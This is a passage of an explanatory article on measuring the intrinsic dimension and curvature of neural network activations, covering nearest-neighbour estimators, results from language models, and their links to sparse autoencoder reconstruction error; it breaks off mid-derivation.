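# Intrinsic dimension and curvature of neural network activations as predictors of how well they can be compressed or decomposed

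## What is measured, and what is it meant to predict?

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers often want a shorter description of these lists, either to store them in less space or to find out what information the network holds at that layer. Such descriptions usually lose some information, and they lose more at some layers than at others. The geometry of the activations may explain this difference. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so a layer's activations for many inputs form a cloud of points. The cloud should be harder to describe if it extends in more independent directions (a higher intrinsic dimension) or bends more sharply (a higher curvature).

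*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test so far of whether the geometry of activations predicts how well they can be decomposed. It measures the geometry of every layer in two of Google's Gemma 2 language models and compares it with the errors of 844 sparse autoencoders, which are learned models that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few reusable parts.

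### Activations as a cloud of points

In an image classifier, a layer with 4,096 units produces 4,096 numbers for each picture. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) treats those numbers as the coordinates of a point, so a thousand pictures give a thousand points in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector for each token throughout the network. Each layer takes this vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its own output to it. Zaher and colleagues took their measurements on the residual stream, which has 2,304 coordinates in Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B (42 layers).

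The activation cloud is the set of activation vectors that one layer produces on a sample of inputs, so it depends on both the network and the sample. Zaher and colleagues estimated its geometry using 50,000 vectors per layer from web text. The ambient dimension is the number of coordinates in each vector. The network's designers choose this number, and it does not describe how the points are arranged.

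Points could in principle scatter through the whole ambient space. The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that they don't, and that they lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension. A manifold of dimension d is a shape whose small patches look like patches of ordinary flat d-dimensional space, as a field on the round Earth looks like part of a plane. At each point of a smooth manifold there is a tangent plane, the flat d-dimensional space that fits the surface best at that point. ("Plane" is a courtesy here, since d may be 20.)

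Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) observe in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* that many AI papers tacitly assume the manifold hypothesis, and they test it by counting neighbours. On a smooth d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a small distance r of a given point grows roughly as r to the power d, so a plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r is a straight line with slope d. An abrupt change of slope is evidence against a smooth surface of low curvature. They applied the test to token embeddings, the fixed table that gives a language model its starting vector for each token. In all four models they examined (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B), some tokens failed the test at a strict significance level, and the local dimension varied considerably from token to token.

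That failure in the embedding table is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle what happens in later layers, because the table contains no context, while the residual stream at those layers mixes in information from the surrounding text. Robinson and colleagues do prove that, under certain conditions, irregularities in the table can persist into a model's output. It seems fairest to treat the smooth surface as a working model and leave open how well it fits. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) rely on it heavily in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, but concede that their use of the word "manifold" is part convention and part hope.

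### Intrinsic and linear dimension

A circle drawn on a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because a single number, the angle, locates any point on it. Its linear dimension is 2, because the smallest flat space that contains it is the plane of the paper.

The two counts can differ by much more. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, a review of brain recordings, describe rings of neural activity that twist like an elastic band. One angle still locates every point, but the ring now extends in three or more straight directions. (They call linear dimension "embedding dimension".) *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) gives a more extreme example, a spiral that winds through a ten-dimensional space with substantial spread along all ten axes.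 Its intrinsic dimension is still 1, because distance along the curve locates every point.

Noise spreads real data at least slightly in every direction, so both counts need a convention. Analysts usually measure linear dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which the points vary most. They then count how many of these directions it takes to reach a chosen share of the total variance. The result depends partly on that threshold, which Jazayeri and Ostojic say is commonly 80%, while Ansuini and colleagues used 90%. Most estimators of intrinsic dimension instead use the distances between near neighbours.

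In trained networks, the gap between the number of straight directions and the intrinsic dimension is large. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 straight directions to reach their threshold but estimated an intrinsic dimension of about 18. When they applied the same estimator to an artificial Gaussian cloud with the same variances and correlations, the estimate was about a hundred times larger and kept rising as they added points. The real layer's low estimate therefore reflects structure beyond its variances and correlations.

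Language models show low values too. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) reports intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 22 in the 768- to 2,048-dimensional spaces of GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models. Zaher and colleagues found about 15 to 26 at the six Gemma layers they studied most closely.

Machine-learning papers also use "intrinsic dimension" to mean the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model can reach a given accuracy on a task. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Prasad, Joshi et al., 2026) uses this definition to compare styles of step-by-step reasoning. This quantity describes training and does not directly describe the shape of an activation cloud.

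### Extrinsic and intrinsic curvature

*The geometry of nonlinear least squares with applications to sloppy models* (2010) uses a sheet of paper rolled into a cylinder to distinguish two kinds of curvature. The cylinder has extrinsic curvature because it bends relative to the surrounding space. It has no intrinsic curvature because rolling the paper doesn't change distances along its surface, so measurements made only along the surface can't detect the roll. A sphere has both kinds, and measurements along its surface can detect the intrinsic curvature because the angles of a large triangle drawn on it add up to more than 180 degrees.

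*Foundations of Riemannian Geometry for Riemannian Optimization* (2026) points out that mathematicians who write "curvature" without a qualifier usually mean intrinsic curvature. For approximating activations, extrinsic curvature matters more. *A geometrical perspective on parametric psychometric models* (2024) notes that one-dimensional curves never have intrinsic curvature, so a circle is intrinsically as flat as a line. But straight lines in the plane still approximate the circle with some error, because its extrinsic curvature is not zero.

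The size of the disagreement is easy to work out. Stand at a point on a circle of radius r and walk a short distance s along it. The gap between the new position and the tangent line is

$$r\left(1-\cos\frac{s}{r}\right)\approx\frac{s^2}{2r}.$$

The curvature of the circle is 1/r, so the gap is half the curvature times the square of the distance. With a radius of 1, a walk of 0.1 ends about 0.005 off the line, and a walk of 0.2 ends about 0.02 off, four times as far. Higher-dimensional surfaces behave the same way, but they can bend by different amounts in different directions, so a single curvature figure for a whole layer is an average over directions as well as points.

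The distance between two activations could be measured by how much the model's next-token prediction changes between them, instead of by straight-line distance. Zaher and colleagues work out that this would leave intrinsic dimension unchanged, as long as every direction of movement had some effect on the prediction, but could change curvature considerably. They kept to straight-line distance because sparse autoencoders minimise error in that distance.

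Dimension and curvature are separate properties. A circle's curvature depends on its radius, but its dimension is always 1. *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) rejects the assumption in earlier work that a data manifold's flatness is linked to its measured dimension. The two may still rise and fall together from layer to layer in a trained network. They do in the Gemma models, which makes it hard to tell which of them is responsible for a given error.

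### Sparse autoencoders and the hypothesis behind them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two halves. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer vector a that is mostly zeros, and the decoder turns a back into an approximation of h:

$$a=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The matrices W and the offsets b come from training on a large number of activations. Each column of the decoder matrix is an atom, a fixed vector in activation space, and the atoms together form the dictionary. Each entry of a is a latent, which sets how much of its atom goes into the sum. The width n is the number of atoms, typically far more than the ambient dimension. The sparsity k is the number of nonzero latents on one input.

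The function φ determines which latents are zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) uses TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so the user fixes k in advance. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which zeroes every latent below a learned threshold. The number of active latents then varies from token to token, and k is the average.

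Zaher and colleagues score the result by normalised mean squared error (NMSE), which for one activation is

$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\|h\|^2}.$$

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 0.2 means the error's squared length is a fifth of the activation's. Gao and colleagues instead divide by the error from always guessing the average activation. If the activations share a large offset, that denominator is smaller, so the same SAE gets a worse score. Error figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

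SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Bhalla and colleagues give, a network represents each concept by a direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, write the same model as

$$h=\sum_i f_i w_i,$$

where w_i is the direction of feature i and f_i is its strength on this input. There can be more features than dimensions, a situation called superposition, in which case some directions must overlap. The network can tolerate the overlap if only a few features are active at once. An SAE is an attempt to run the sum backwards and recover the directions as atoms and the strengths as latents.

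If the hypothesis holds exactly, activations can have a low intrinsic dimension and a high linear dimension without any curvature. Suppose each input activates 20 independent features. The activations near any one point then form a flat 20-dimensional patch. Other inputs activate different sets of 20 features, so their patches point in other directions, and the full set of activations may need hundreds or thousands of linear dimensions. Ansuini and colleagues took the gap between an intrinsic dimension of 18 and a linear dimension of 200 in VGG-16 as a sign of curved manifolds. They may be right, but flat patches would also produce a gap, so curvature has to be measured directly.

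### Compression, decomposition and the prediction

An SAE with 50 active latents compresses a Gemma 2 2B activation by replacing its 2,304 coordinates with 50 strengths and the labels of 50 atoms. Interpretability researchers also want to decompose the activation into a few parts that each mean something. An SAE can succeed at compression and fail completely at decomposition. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing atoms densely throughout the space, but it would amount to a lookup table with no structure worth studying. NMSE measures the quality of the compression, so a low value is at best indirect evidence of a good decomposition.

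According to Zaher and colleagues, geometry should predict how the error changes as the dictionary grows. Higher intrinsic dimension means the atoms must cover more tangent directions, and higher curvature shrinks the region over which each atom fits well. Layers with more of both should therefore gain less from a wider dictionary. This prediction would be useful in practice if it succeeded, because measuring the geometry takes much less compute than measuring the error. The dimension estimator of Ansuini and colleagues takes seconds on a desktop computer for about 10,000 points, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens.

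### The cloud of a layer and the manifold of a concept

A second line of research studies one concept at a time, rather than everything a layer produces on varied text. Bhalla and colleagues wrote template sentences in which only one thing changes, such as a temperature, a colour or a day of the week, and recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19. The activations for each concept formed a smooth curve or surface, called a concept manifold. Colours, for instance, formed a bowl, with hue varying around it.

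To connect the two objects, Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from the manifold of each concept present. The linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. They use this model so that they can reason rigorously, and they do not claim that real networks obey it.

The geometry of a layer's activations may reveal little about the geometry of the individual concepts in them, and vice versa. Suppose the activations are sums of ten concepts, each lying on its own circle, with the circles in separate planes. Each circle has intrinsic dimension 1 and linear dimension 2, while the activations have intrinsic dimension 10 and linear dimension 20. A layer with a measured intrinsic dimension of 20 might therefore contain twenty simple curves or a few complicated surfaces. Curvature has the same problem. A strongly curved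 concept that rarely occurs in the sample will hardly change the layer's average curvature, and a neighbourhood that spans several flat patches can look curved even when every concept is a straight ray.

Reconstruction quality has the same problem. Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the layer's activations, yet these SAEs still spread the geometry of single concepts over many partly redundant atoms.

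## How is intrinsic dimension measured in a network?

Nobody can see a surface in 2,304-dimensional space, so researchers infer its dimension from the distances between sampled activations. They start from the counting rule that Robinson and colleagues used to test token embeddings, in which the number of neighbours within distance r grows roughly as r to the power d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Doubling r doubles the count on a curve, quadruples it on a surface, and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions.

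Estimating intrinsic dimension by counting the neighbours within a given radius is impractical when the dimension is high. In 20 dimensions, if a ball around an activation contains one neighbour, a ball of twice the radius should contain about a million, and samples are far smaller than that. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) point out in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* that counting methods need a sample that grows exponentially with the dimension. The estimators in common use instead fix the number of neighbours and measure how far away they are.

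### Dimension at a single point

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, identify the quantity that these estimators aim at as the pointwise dimension. Let P(x, r) be the probability that a randomly drawn activation lands within distance r of the point x. The pointwise dimension at x is

$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log P(x,r)}{\log r}.$$

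If the probability equals c times r to the power d, for some constant c, the fraction equals d + log c / log r. The second term approaches zero as r shrinks, leaving d. The dimension can vary from point to point, but if almost all points share the same value, we can call it the dimension of the whole cloud.

A finite sample never reaches the limit of zero radius, because a ball centred on one point contains no other points once its radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbour. Every practical estimate is therefore made at some finite distance, on the assumption that the same pattern holds at smaller distances.

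### The two-nearest-neighbour estimator

Facco and colleagues designed their estimator, TwoNN, to work at the shortest distances available in the sample. For each point it needs only r₁ and r₂, the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The derivation assumes only that the points around any given point are scattered at random with constant density, at least as far out as the second neighbour.

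Picture a ball around the point that just reaches the first neighbour, and a shell that fills the gap between the first neighbour and the second. Their volumes are

$$v_1=\omega_d\,r_1^{\,d},\qquad v_2=\omega_d\,(r_2^{\,d}-r_1^{\,d}),$$

where ω_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. With random scattering, the two volumes behave like the waiting times between clicks of a Geiger counter. They are independent, and both follow the same exponential distribution, whose average depends only on the density. Dividing one by the other cancels the density:

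$$\Pr\left(\frac{v_2}{v_1}>R\right)=\frac{1}{1+R}.$$

Now write μ for the ratio r₂/r₁. The volume formulas give v₂/v₁ = μ^d − 1, so the probability that μ exceeds some value m is

$$\Pr(\mu>m)=m^{-d}.$$

Statisticians know this as a Pareto distribution. Its only unknown is d. Taking natural logarithms makes it simpler still, because log μ then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The average log ratio in a sample of N points estimates 1/d, and turning it upside down gives the estimate of the dimension:

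$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\mu_i}.$$

Suppose the average log ratio is 0.05 at one layer and 0.04 at another. The estimated dimensions are 1/0.05 = 20 and 1/0.04 = 25. The second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first in the 20-dimensional layer and about 4% farther in the 25-dimensional one, a difference of only one percentage point. The gaps are this small because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its boundary in high dimensions, so successive neighbours are at almost the same distance.

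Random error is still small because every point contributes a ratio. If the ratios were independent, the standard error would be about d divided by the square root of N. For a dimension of 20, that is 0.2 with 10,000 activations and 0.5 with 1,800. The ratios have no units, so multiplying every activation in a layer by ten does not change the estimate. A more serious error comes from assuming constant density. This assumption tends to fail in high dimensions, and the estimates then tend to be too low.

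Facco and colleagues estimated d by fitting a line rather than using the averaging formula. Under the Pareto distribution, a plot of −log(1 − F) against log μ, where F is the fraction of points with a ratio smaller than μ, is a straight line through the origin with slope d. They tested the fit on three artificial clouds of 2,500 points. The estimate was 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions). It was only 6.05 for a 20-dimensional cloud with a few very remote points, because some enormous ratios lowered the slope. After they dropped the 10% of points with the largest ratios, the three estimates were 13.91, 2.01 and 22.16, and they used that rule from then on.

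*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also gives a median version. Half of the ratios should exceed 2 to the power 1/d, so d is log 2 divided by the logarithm of the median ratio. Papers that report "TwoNN" may therefore have used an average, a trimmed line fit or a median. The choice hardly matters for a clean point cloud, but it can matter a great deal for one with outliers, as the third example showed.

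### Using more neighbours

Levina and Bickel had already proposed an estimator of this family in 2004. It uses K neighbours instead of two. If T_i(x) is the distance from x to its i-th neighbour, Schulte and Rügamer give the estimate at x as

$$\hat d(x)=\frac{K-1}{\sum_{i<K}\log\bigl(T_K(x)/T_i(x)\bigr)}.$$

The formula is a maximum likelihood estimator (MLE), meaning it gives the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. When K = 2, the sum has one term, log(T₂/T₁), and the formula becomes the TwoNN estimate for one point.

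A plain average of these local estimates gives too high a figure for the layer. Suppose two points have average log ratios of 0.04 and 0.06. Their local estimates are the inverses, 25 and about 16.7, which average 20.8. Averaging the log ratios first gives 0.05, and inverting that gives 20. The plain average is higher because inverting raises the estimate more when a log ratio is too low than it lowers the estimate when the ratio is too high by the same amount. Under the constant-density assumption, the plain average overshoots by a factor of (K − 1)/(K − 2), which makes it a third too high for K = 5 and about 6% too high for K = 20.

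MacKay and Ghahramani's 2005 correction takes the harmonic mean of the local estimates, by averaging their inverses and inverting the result. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this pooled form in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, but *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) lists both the arithmetic and the harmonic mean as ways to combine local estimates.

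Using more neighbours makes the estimate at each point more stable, but it also enlarges the region over which the density has to be constant and the surface nearly flat. TwoNN keeps that region as small as it can, which makes it sensitive to noise. In *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions and added random noise to each coordinate. The spiral's true dimension is 1, because all three coordinates were computed from a single number. TwoNN returned 2.99, because the three-dimensional noise dominated the gaps between the closest points.

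Using only a subsample of the points can reduce the effect of noise on the estimate, because neighbours in a smaller sample are farther apart. Facco and colleagues tested this on 50,000 points from a flat plane with slight noise in 20 further directions. Subsamples of around 1,000 points gave an estimate of 2, and larger subsamples gave higher values because neighbours were close enough for the noise to affect the result. The researchers recommend looking for a plateau, a range of sample sizes over which the estimate stays constant. However, discarding points makes the estimate less precise.

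Denti and colleagues' estimator, GRIDE (generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator), changes the distance without discarding points. It compares the K-th neighbour with the one at half that rank: the 4th with the 2nd, the 64th with the 32nd, and so on. For the ratio μ of those two distances, constant density implies the probability density

$$f(\mu)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{K/2-1}}{B(K/2,K/2)\;\mu^{d(K-1)+1}},$$

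where B is the beta function and serves only to make the probabilities add up to 1. Setting K = 2 recovers TwoNN. For larger K there is no tidy formula for the estimate, so a computer searches for the d that makes the observed ratios most likely. The idea is still the counting rule: a ball with twice as many points should have about twice the volume, so its radius should be larger by a factor of about 2 to the power 1/d. In 20 dimensions that is 3.5%.

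An analyst repeats the calculation at several values of K and again looks for a plateau. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), for example, ran GRIDE at six neighbour counts from 16 to 512 in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. Readers who compare papers should check which neighbour the stated "scale" refers to. Osman and colleagues name it after the farther neighbour, and other papers name it after the nearer one, so a scale of 32 in one paper can be a scale of 64 in another. (K here always means the farther.)

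Nearly all published intrinsic dimension estimates for neural networks come from TwoNN, the MLE or GRIDE, but new estimators keep appearing. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) averages −log log of a neighbour-distance ratio. In large samples, this average increases linearly with the log of the intrinsic dimension. The method must first estimate the line's slope and intercept for the given sample size.

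### Linear measures

The usual linear measure, the number of PCA directions needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, depends on the threshold. The participation ratio avoids that choice. If λ_i is the variance along the i-th direction, it is

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is m. If the variances of those m directions are unequal, the ratio is less than m, because squaring the variances gives the largest ones extra weight.

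The participation ratio and the number of directions needed to reach a variance threshold can differ widely. For example, a Gaussian cloud with a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along each of 100 others has a total variance of 200, so its participation ratio is 40,000/10,100, or about 4. Reaching 80% of the variance takes 61 directions, and reaching 90% takes 81. The cloud's intrinsic dimension is 101, since its points can move in every one of those directions, although a nearest-neighbour estimator would need an enormous sample to recover that value. In trained networks, intrinsic dimension is usually the smallest of these numbers, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

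Linear measures depend only on variances and correlations, so they give the same result for the last hidden layer of VGG-16 and for Ansuini and colleagues' Gaussian imitation of it. They give the exact number of coordinates PCA would need to store the activations at a given loss. Nearest-neighbour estimates apply instead to descriptions that can change from one part of the cloud of activations to another.

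### Image and protein networks

Early measurements of image networks gave low values. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated the dimension of two networks' 512-number image representations as 16 for SphereFace, a face-recognition network, and 19 for ResNet, an image classifier. They also trained a second network to compress the representations to the estimated dimension, to test whether they were still useful at that size. Reducing 512 coordinates to 19 lowered accuracy on a 100-class image task from 83.4% to 77.0%. Because some useful information was lost, though most survived, the estimate is better read as a rough guide than as an exact count of the coordinates the network needs.

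Ansuini and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the layers of image classifiers and found that it rises in the early layers and then falls towards the output. In the last hidden layers of various networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was between 13 and 24, and networks with lower values tended to be more accurate on new images.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues looked for the same shape in two families of transformers trained without labels. ESM-2 fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT (iGPT) predicts the next pixel of a picture. They averaged the activations over all positions in each input, so that each protein or picture became one point, and applied TwoNN to 25,299 proteins and 90,000 pictures.

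In the protein models, the intrinsic dimension rose to a peak in the first third of the network, at about 20, 25 and 32 for models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then fell to a long plateau between 5 and 7 in all three models, and rose again near the output. In the image models, the dimension also peaked early, at about 25, 28 and 32. In the two larger image models, it then fell to a minimum of about 22 roughly 40% of the way through the network, and rose to a second, shallower peak later.

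The profile develops during training. For iGPT, the curve was flat before training. In both families, the early peak formed before the later layers fell to their low values. In a check on a smaller image dataset, Valeriani and colleagues found that averaging over positions lowered the estimates but left the curve qualitatively the same.

### Language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) extended the measurement of intrinsic dimension to text. They studied five models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral), each with 32 layers and an ambient dimension of 4,096. The inputs were 20-token sequences from novels, Wikipedia and a mixed collection called the Pile, with 50,000 sequences from each source in batches of 10,000. They kept only the last token's activation from each sequence,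 because in these models only that activation draws on the whole sequence.

They used GRIDE and chose the neighbour count for each model and source by looking for a plateau. In most cases this meant comparing roughly the 32nd neighbour with the 64th. Halving or doubling the count barely changed the curves. The estimated dimensions were in the tens, against 4,096 coordinates, and had a clear peak in all five models. In four of them the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, while in OPT it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the output.

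In January 2026, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues repeated the measurement in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena*, using TwoNN on 50,000 sequences of 100 words from Wikipedia. Their six models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and included Gemma 2 9B, one of the two models in Zaher and colleagues' SAE study. Intrinsic dimension again peaked in the middle layers of every model, with a second peak late in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen. The earlier study used a different estimator, shorter inputs and several different models, so the mid-layer peak seems robust in estimates for the last tokens of ordinary text.

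The height of the peak in intrinsic dimension varies with the input text. Baroni and colleagues found lower maxima for short artificial sentences than for 100-word sequences. When they built these sentences from two, three or four clauses, the longer ones had higher dimensions. Osman and colleagues report that the variety of final words in the sample also changes the estimates. A statement such as "this layer has dimension 20" is therefore incomplete without a description of the text.

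*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* covers six smaller models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Its sample is different in kind: about 1,800 activations per layer, taken at every token position in passages from Wikipedia rather than at the ends of separate sequences. *Latent Semantic Manifolds* reports these peak values, leaving out the embedding layer:

| Model | Ambient dimension | TwoNN peak | TwoNN peak as share of ambient dimension | MLE peak |
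|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 19.2 | 2.5% | 23.1 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 2.5% | 25.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 2.8% | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 20.2 | 1.3% | 27.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 1.0% | 29.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 1.1% | 29.8 |

The TwoNN peaks lie between 19 and 22, or 1 to 3% of the ambient dimension. The peak is nearly the same in all six models, so the percentage falls mainly because the larger models use longer vectors. From OPT-125M to OPT-1.3B, for example, the ambient dimension more than doubles, but the peak rises by only 1.4. Larger models in other studies show somewhat more growth. Cheng and colleagues found higher peaks in bigger Pythia models, with most of the increase between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and much less between 6.9 and 12 billion.

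The last column shows that the measured dimension depends on the estimator. The paper describes TwoNN and the MLE as being in strong agreement from the first layer onwards, with the MLE slightly higher. Both estimates rise to the middle layers and then fall, a shape the paper calls an hourglass, though "hump" would describe it better. But the MLE peaks are 20 to 39% above the TwoNN peaks for the same activations. The smallest gap, 3.9 for GPT-2, is larger than the spread of the TwoNN peaks across the six models, which is 2.9. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a TwoNN figure from one paper with an MLE figure from another.

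### The peak as a phase of abstraction

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the stage where a language model first forms an abstract representation of its input, which captures grammar and meaning instead of the particular words. Several pieces of evidence support this interpretation, but Schulte and Rügamer dispute that such profiles show dimension at all.

As a first check, Cheng and colleagues scrambled the order of the tokens in each source, and the dimension stayed low throughout the network. Scrambled text is harder to predict than real text, so the peak can't simply reflect how unpredictable the input is. A small caveat is that they chose neighbour counts separately for real and scrambled text. The two counts differ in 12 of the 15 comparisons, sometimes by a factor of four, so scale may account for part of the gap. Still, the training history supports the same conclusion, since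 the peak grew and sharpened during training in Pythia, the only model whose intermediate versions they examined.

They then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to extract particular facts from each layer. Probes for surface facts, such as sentence length, got worse as the dimension rose. Probes that had to detect swapped words or a word that makes no sense in context reached or came close to their best accuracy within the peak. OPT gives the most persuasive evidence that the peak and the probe results are linked, rather than both just happening to fall in the middle of most networks. Its peak comes about ten layers later than the other models', and both changes in probe accuracy come later too.

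Baroni and colleagues tested this interpretation with sentences that differ by a single repeated word. A chain of clauses joined by "and" has a flat structure, and replacing each "and" with "that" nests every clause inside the one before. With four clauses, the nested sentences had a higher dimension in all six models, and the difference usually emerged within the peak or just before it. With two clauses, the dimensions differed little or not at all. They also deleted layers one at a time and recorded how often the model still predicted the same next token. In four of the six models, deleting a layer in the peak noticeably lowered this rate for these sentences. In Gemma, however, the rate fell more for the flat sentences than for the nested ones, and in Qwen the sensitive layers came just after the peak.

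Deleting a layer removes everything it computes, so the experiment shows that the layers matter but not whether their high dimension matters. Cheng and colleagues proposed testing this more directly by constraining a layer's dimension and seeing what the model can no longer do.

Valeriani and colleagues instead place abstraction in the layers after the peak, where intrinsic dimension is low. They measured it by the fraction of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. For proteins with a distant common ancestor, that fraction grew during the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau and dropped to 0.4 at the last hidden layer. For images, it was highest near the minimum between the two peaks. In a preliminary test on the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, sentences with the same sentiment similarly clustered best at the first minimum.

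Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to method. They trained probes on last tokens, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged over positions and used nearest neighbours. The two results may well be compatible, because a probe can detect a fact that accounts for only a small part of the distances between activations, while neighbours share a label only if the fact accounts for a large part. Information about meaning could become available at the peak and dominate the distances only later, once the network has discarded other information. Probe accuracy mostly stayed high in the layers after the peak, which fits this account.

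Zhang and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of language model activations fell in the middle layers, where Cheng and colleagues had found a rise. Zhang's group recorded activations, chiefly from Qwen3, while the models worked through school mathematics problems, taking one activation per generated token. In the same middle layers, a probe trained on abstract patterns such as ABBA in one set of words transferred best to a different set, and the identity of the visible token was harder to recover. Zhang and colleagues concluded that middle layers form abstract rules in a low-dimensional space. Their sample consists of successive steps in worked solutions rather than the ends of unrelated passages, and this difference alone could change how the estimated dimension varies across layers. But two groups have now linked abstraction in the middle layers to opposite changes in dimension,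 so a high or low estimate cannot by itself identify the layers where abstraction happens.

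## How is curvature measured in a network?

TwoNN can estimate a layer's intrinsic dimension from each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbors. Curvature is harder to measure because it is a second-order quantity. It describes how a surface bends away from its tangent plane, and the gap between them is tiny near the point of contact because it grows with the square of the distance from that point. An estimator has to locate the tangent plane from a few noisy points, then measure deviations that may be smaller than the noise.

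Curvature is harder to measure from closer neighbours, because halving the distance cuts the gap between the surface and its flat approximation to a quarter while the noise stays the same size. The bend is larger across more distant neighbours, but they may lie on a part of the surface that curves differently.

Estimating curvature also involves many unknowns, because a full second-order description of a d-dimensional surface near one point needs d(d+1)/2 coefficients for every direction perpendicular to the tangent plane. For d = 20 in Gemma 2 2B, that is 210 coefficients in each of 2,284 directions, or almost 480,000 in total. Each neighbour supplies one equation per direction, so the fit needs at least 210 neighbours, all close enough for a second-order description to hold. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) noted that existing curvature estimators came from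 computer vision, and left extending them to high dimensions as an open task.

Because each point has too few neighbours, some neural network researchers estimate only a single average curvature per point, while others generate extra inputs to supply more neighbours.

### Separating the surface, the bend and the noise

*Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets I* (Little, Maggioni and Rosasco, 2012) developed the method behind the averaging approach. The method takes the points inside a ball around a fixed centre, finds the directions of greatest variance, and repeats for balls of other sizes. As the ball grows, the spread along the surface increases in proportion to the radius, while the spread caused by bending increases with the square of the radius, as *Iterated Diffusion Maps for Feature Identification* (2015) also derives. Noise adds roughly the same spread at every radius larger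 than the noise itself.

An example in *LatentGandr* (2026) has 100 directions, of which nine belong to the surface, one reflects its curvature and 90 contain only noise. The three groups can be told apart only within a certain range of radii. In a noisy three-dimensional test, *Iterated Diffusion Maps for Feature Identification* found that all three directions grew at the tangent rate when the balls were small, so noise had made the shape appear to fill all three dimensions.

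In the 2017 journal version of their work, Little and colleagues prove that, at the informative radii, the variances measured from noisy samples are close to the noiseless ones once the number of points in the ball is proportional to the intrinsic dimension. A full second-order fit needs many more points. However, *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) points out that subtracting an estimate of the noise does not fully correct the variances, because noise also affects which points fall inside the ball.

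Little and colleagues applied their method to estimating dimension, for which curvature is a distortion. Zaher and colleagues turned this distortion into a measurement.

### Multi-scale curvature

Zaher and colleagues first dropped the longest 5% and the shortest 5% of each layer's activation vectors, so that a few extreme ones would not distort the neighbourhoods. They set the number of tangent directions, d, to the median of the layer's pointwise TwoNN estimates. Then, for an activation h, they took the displacements u₁ to u_K that lead to its K nearest neighbours and computed the matrix

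$$C_K=\frac{u_1u_1^{\top}+\dots+u_Ku_K^{\top}}{K}.$$

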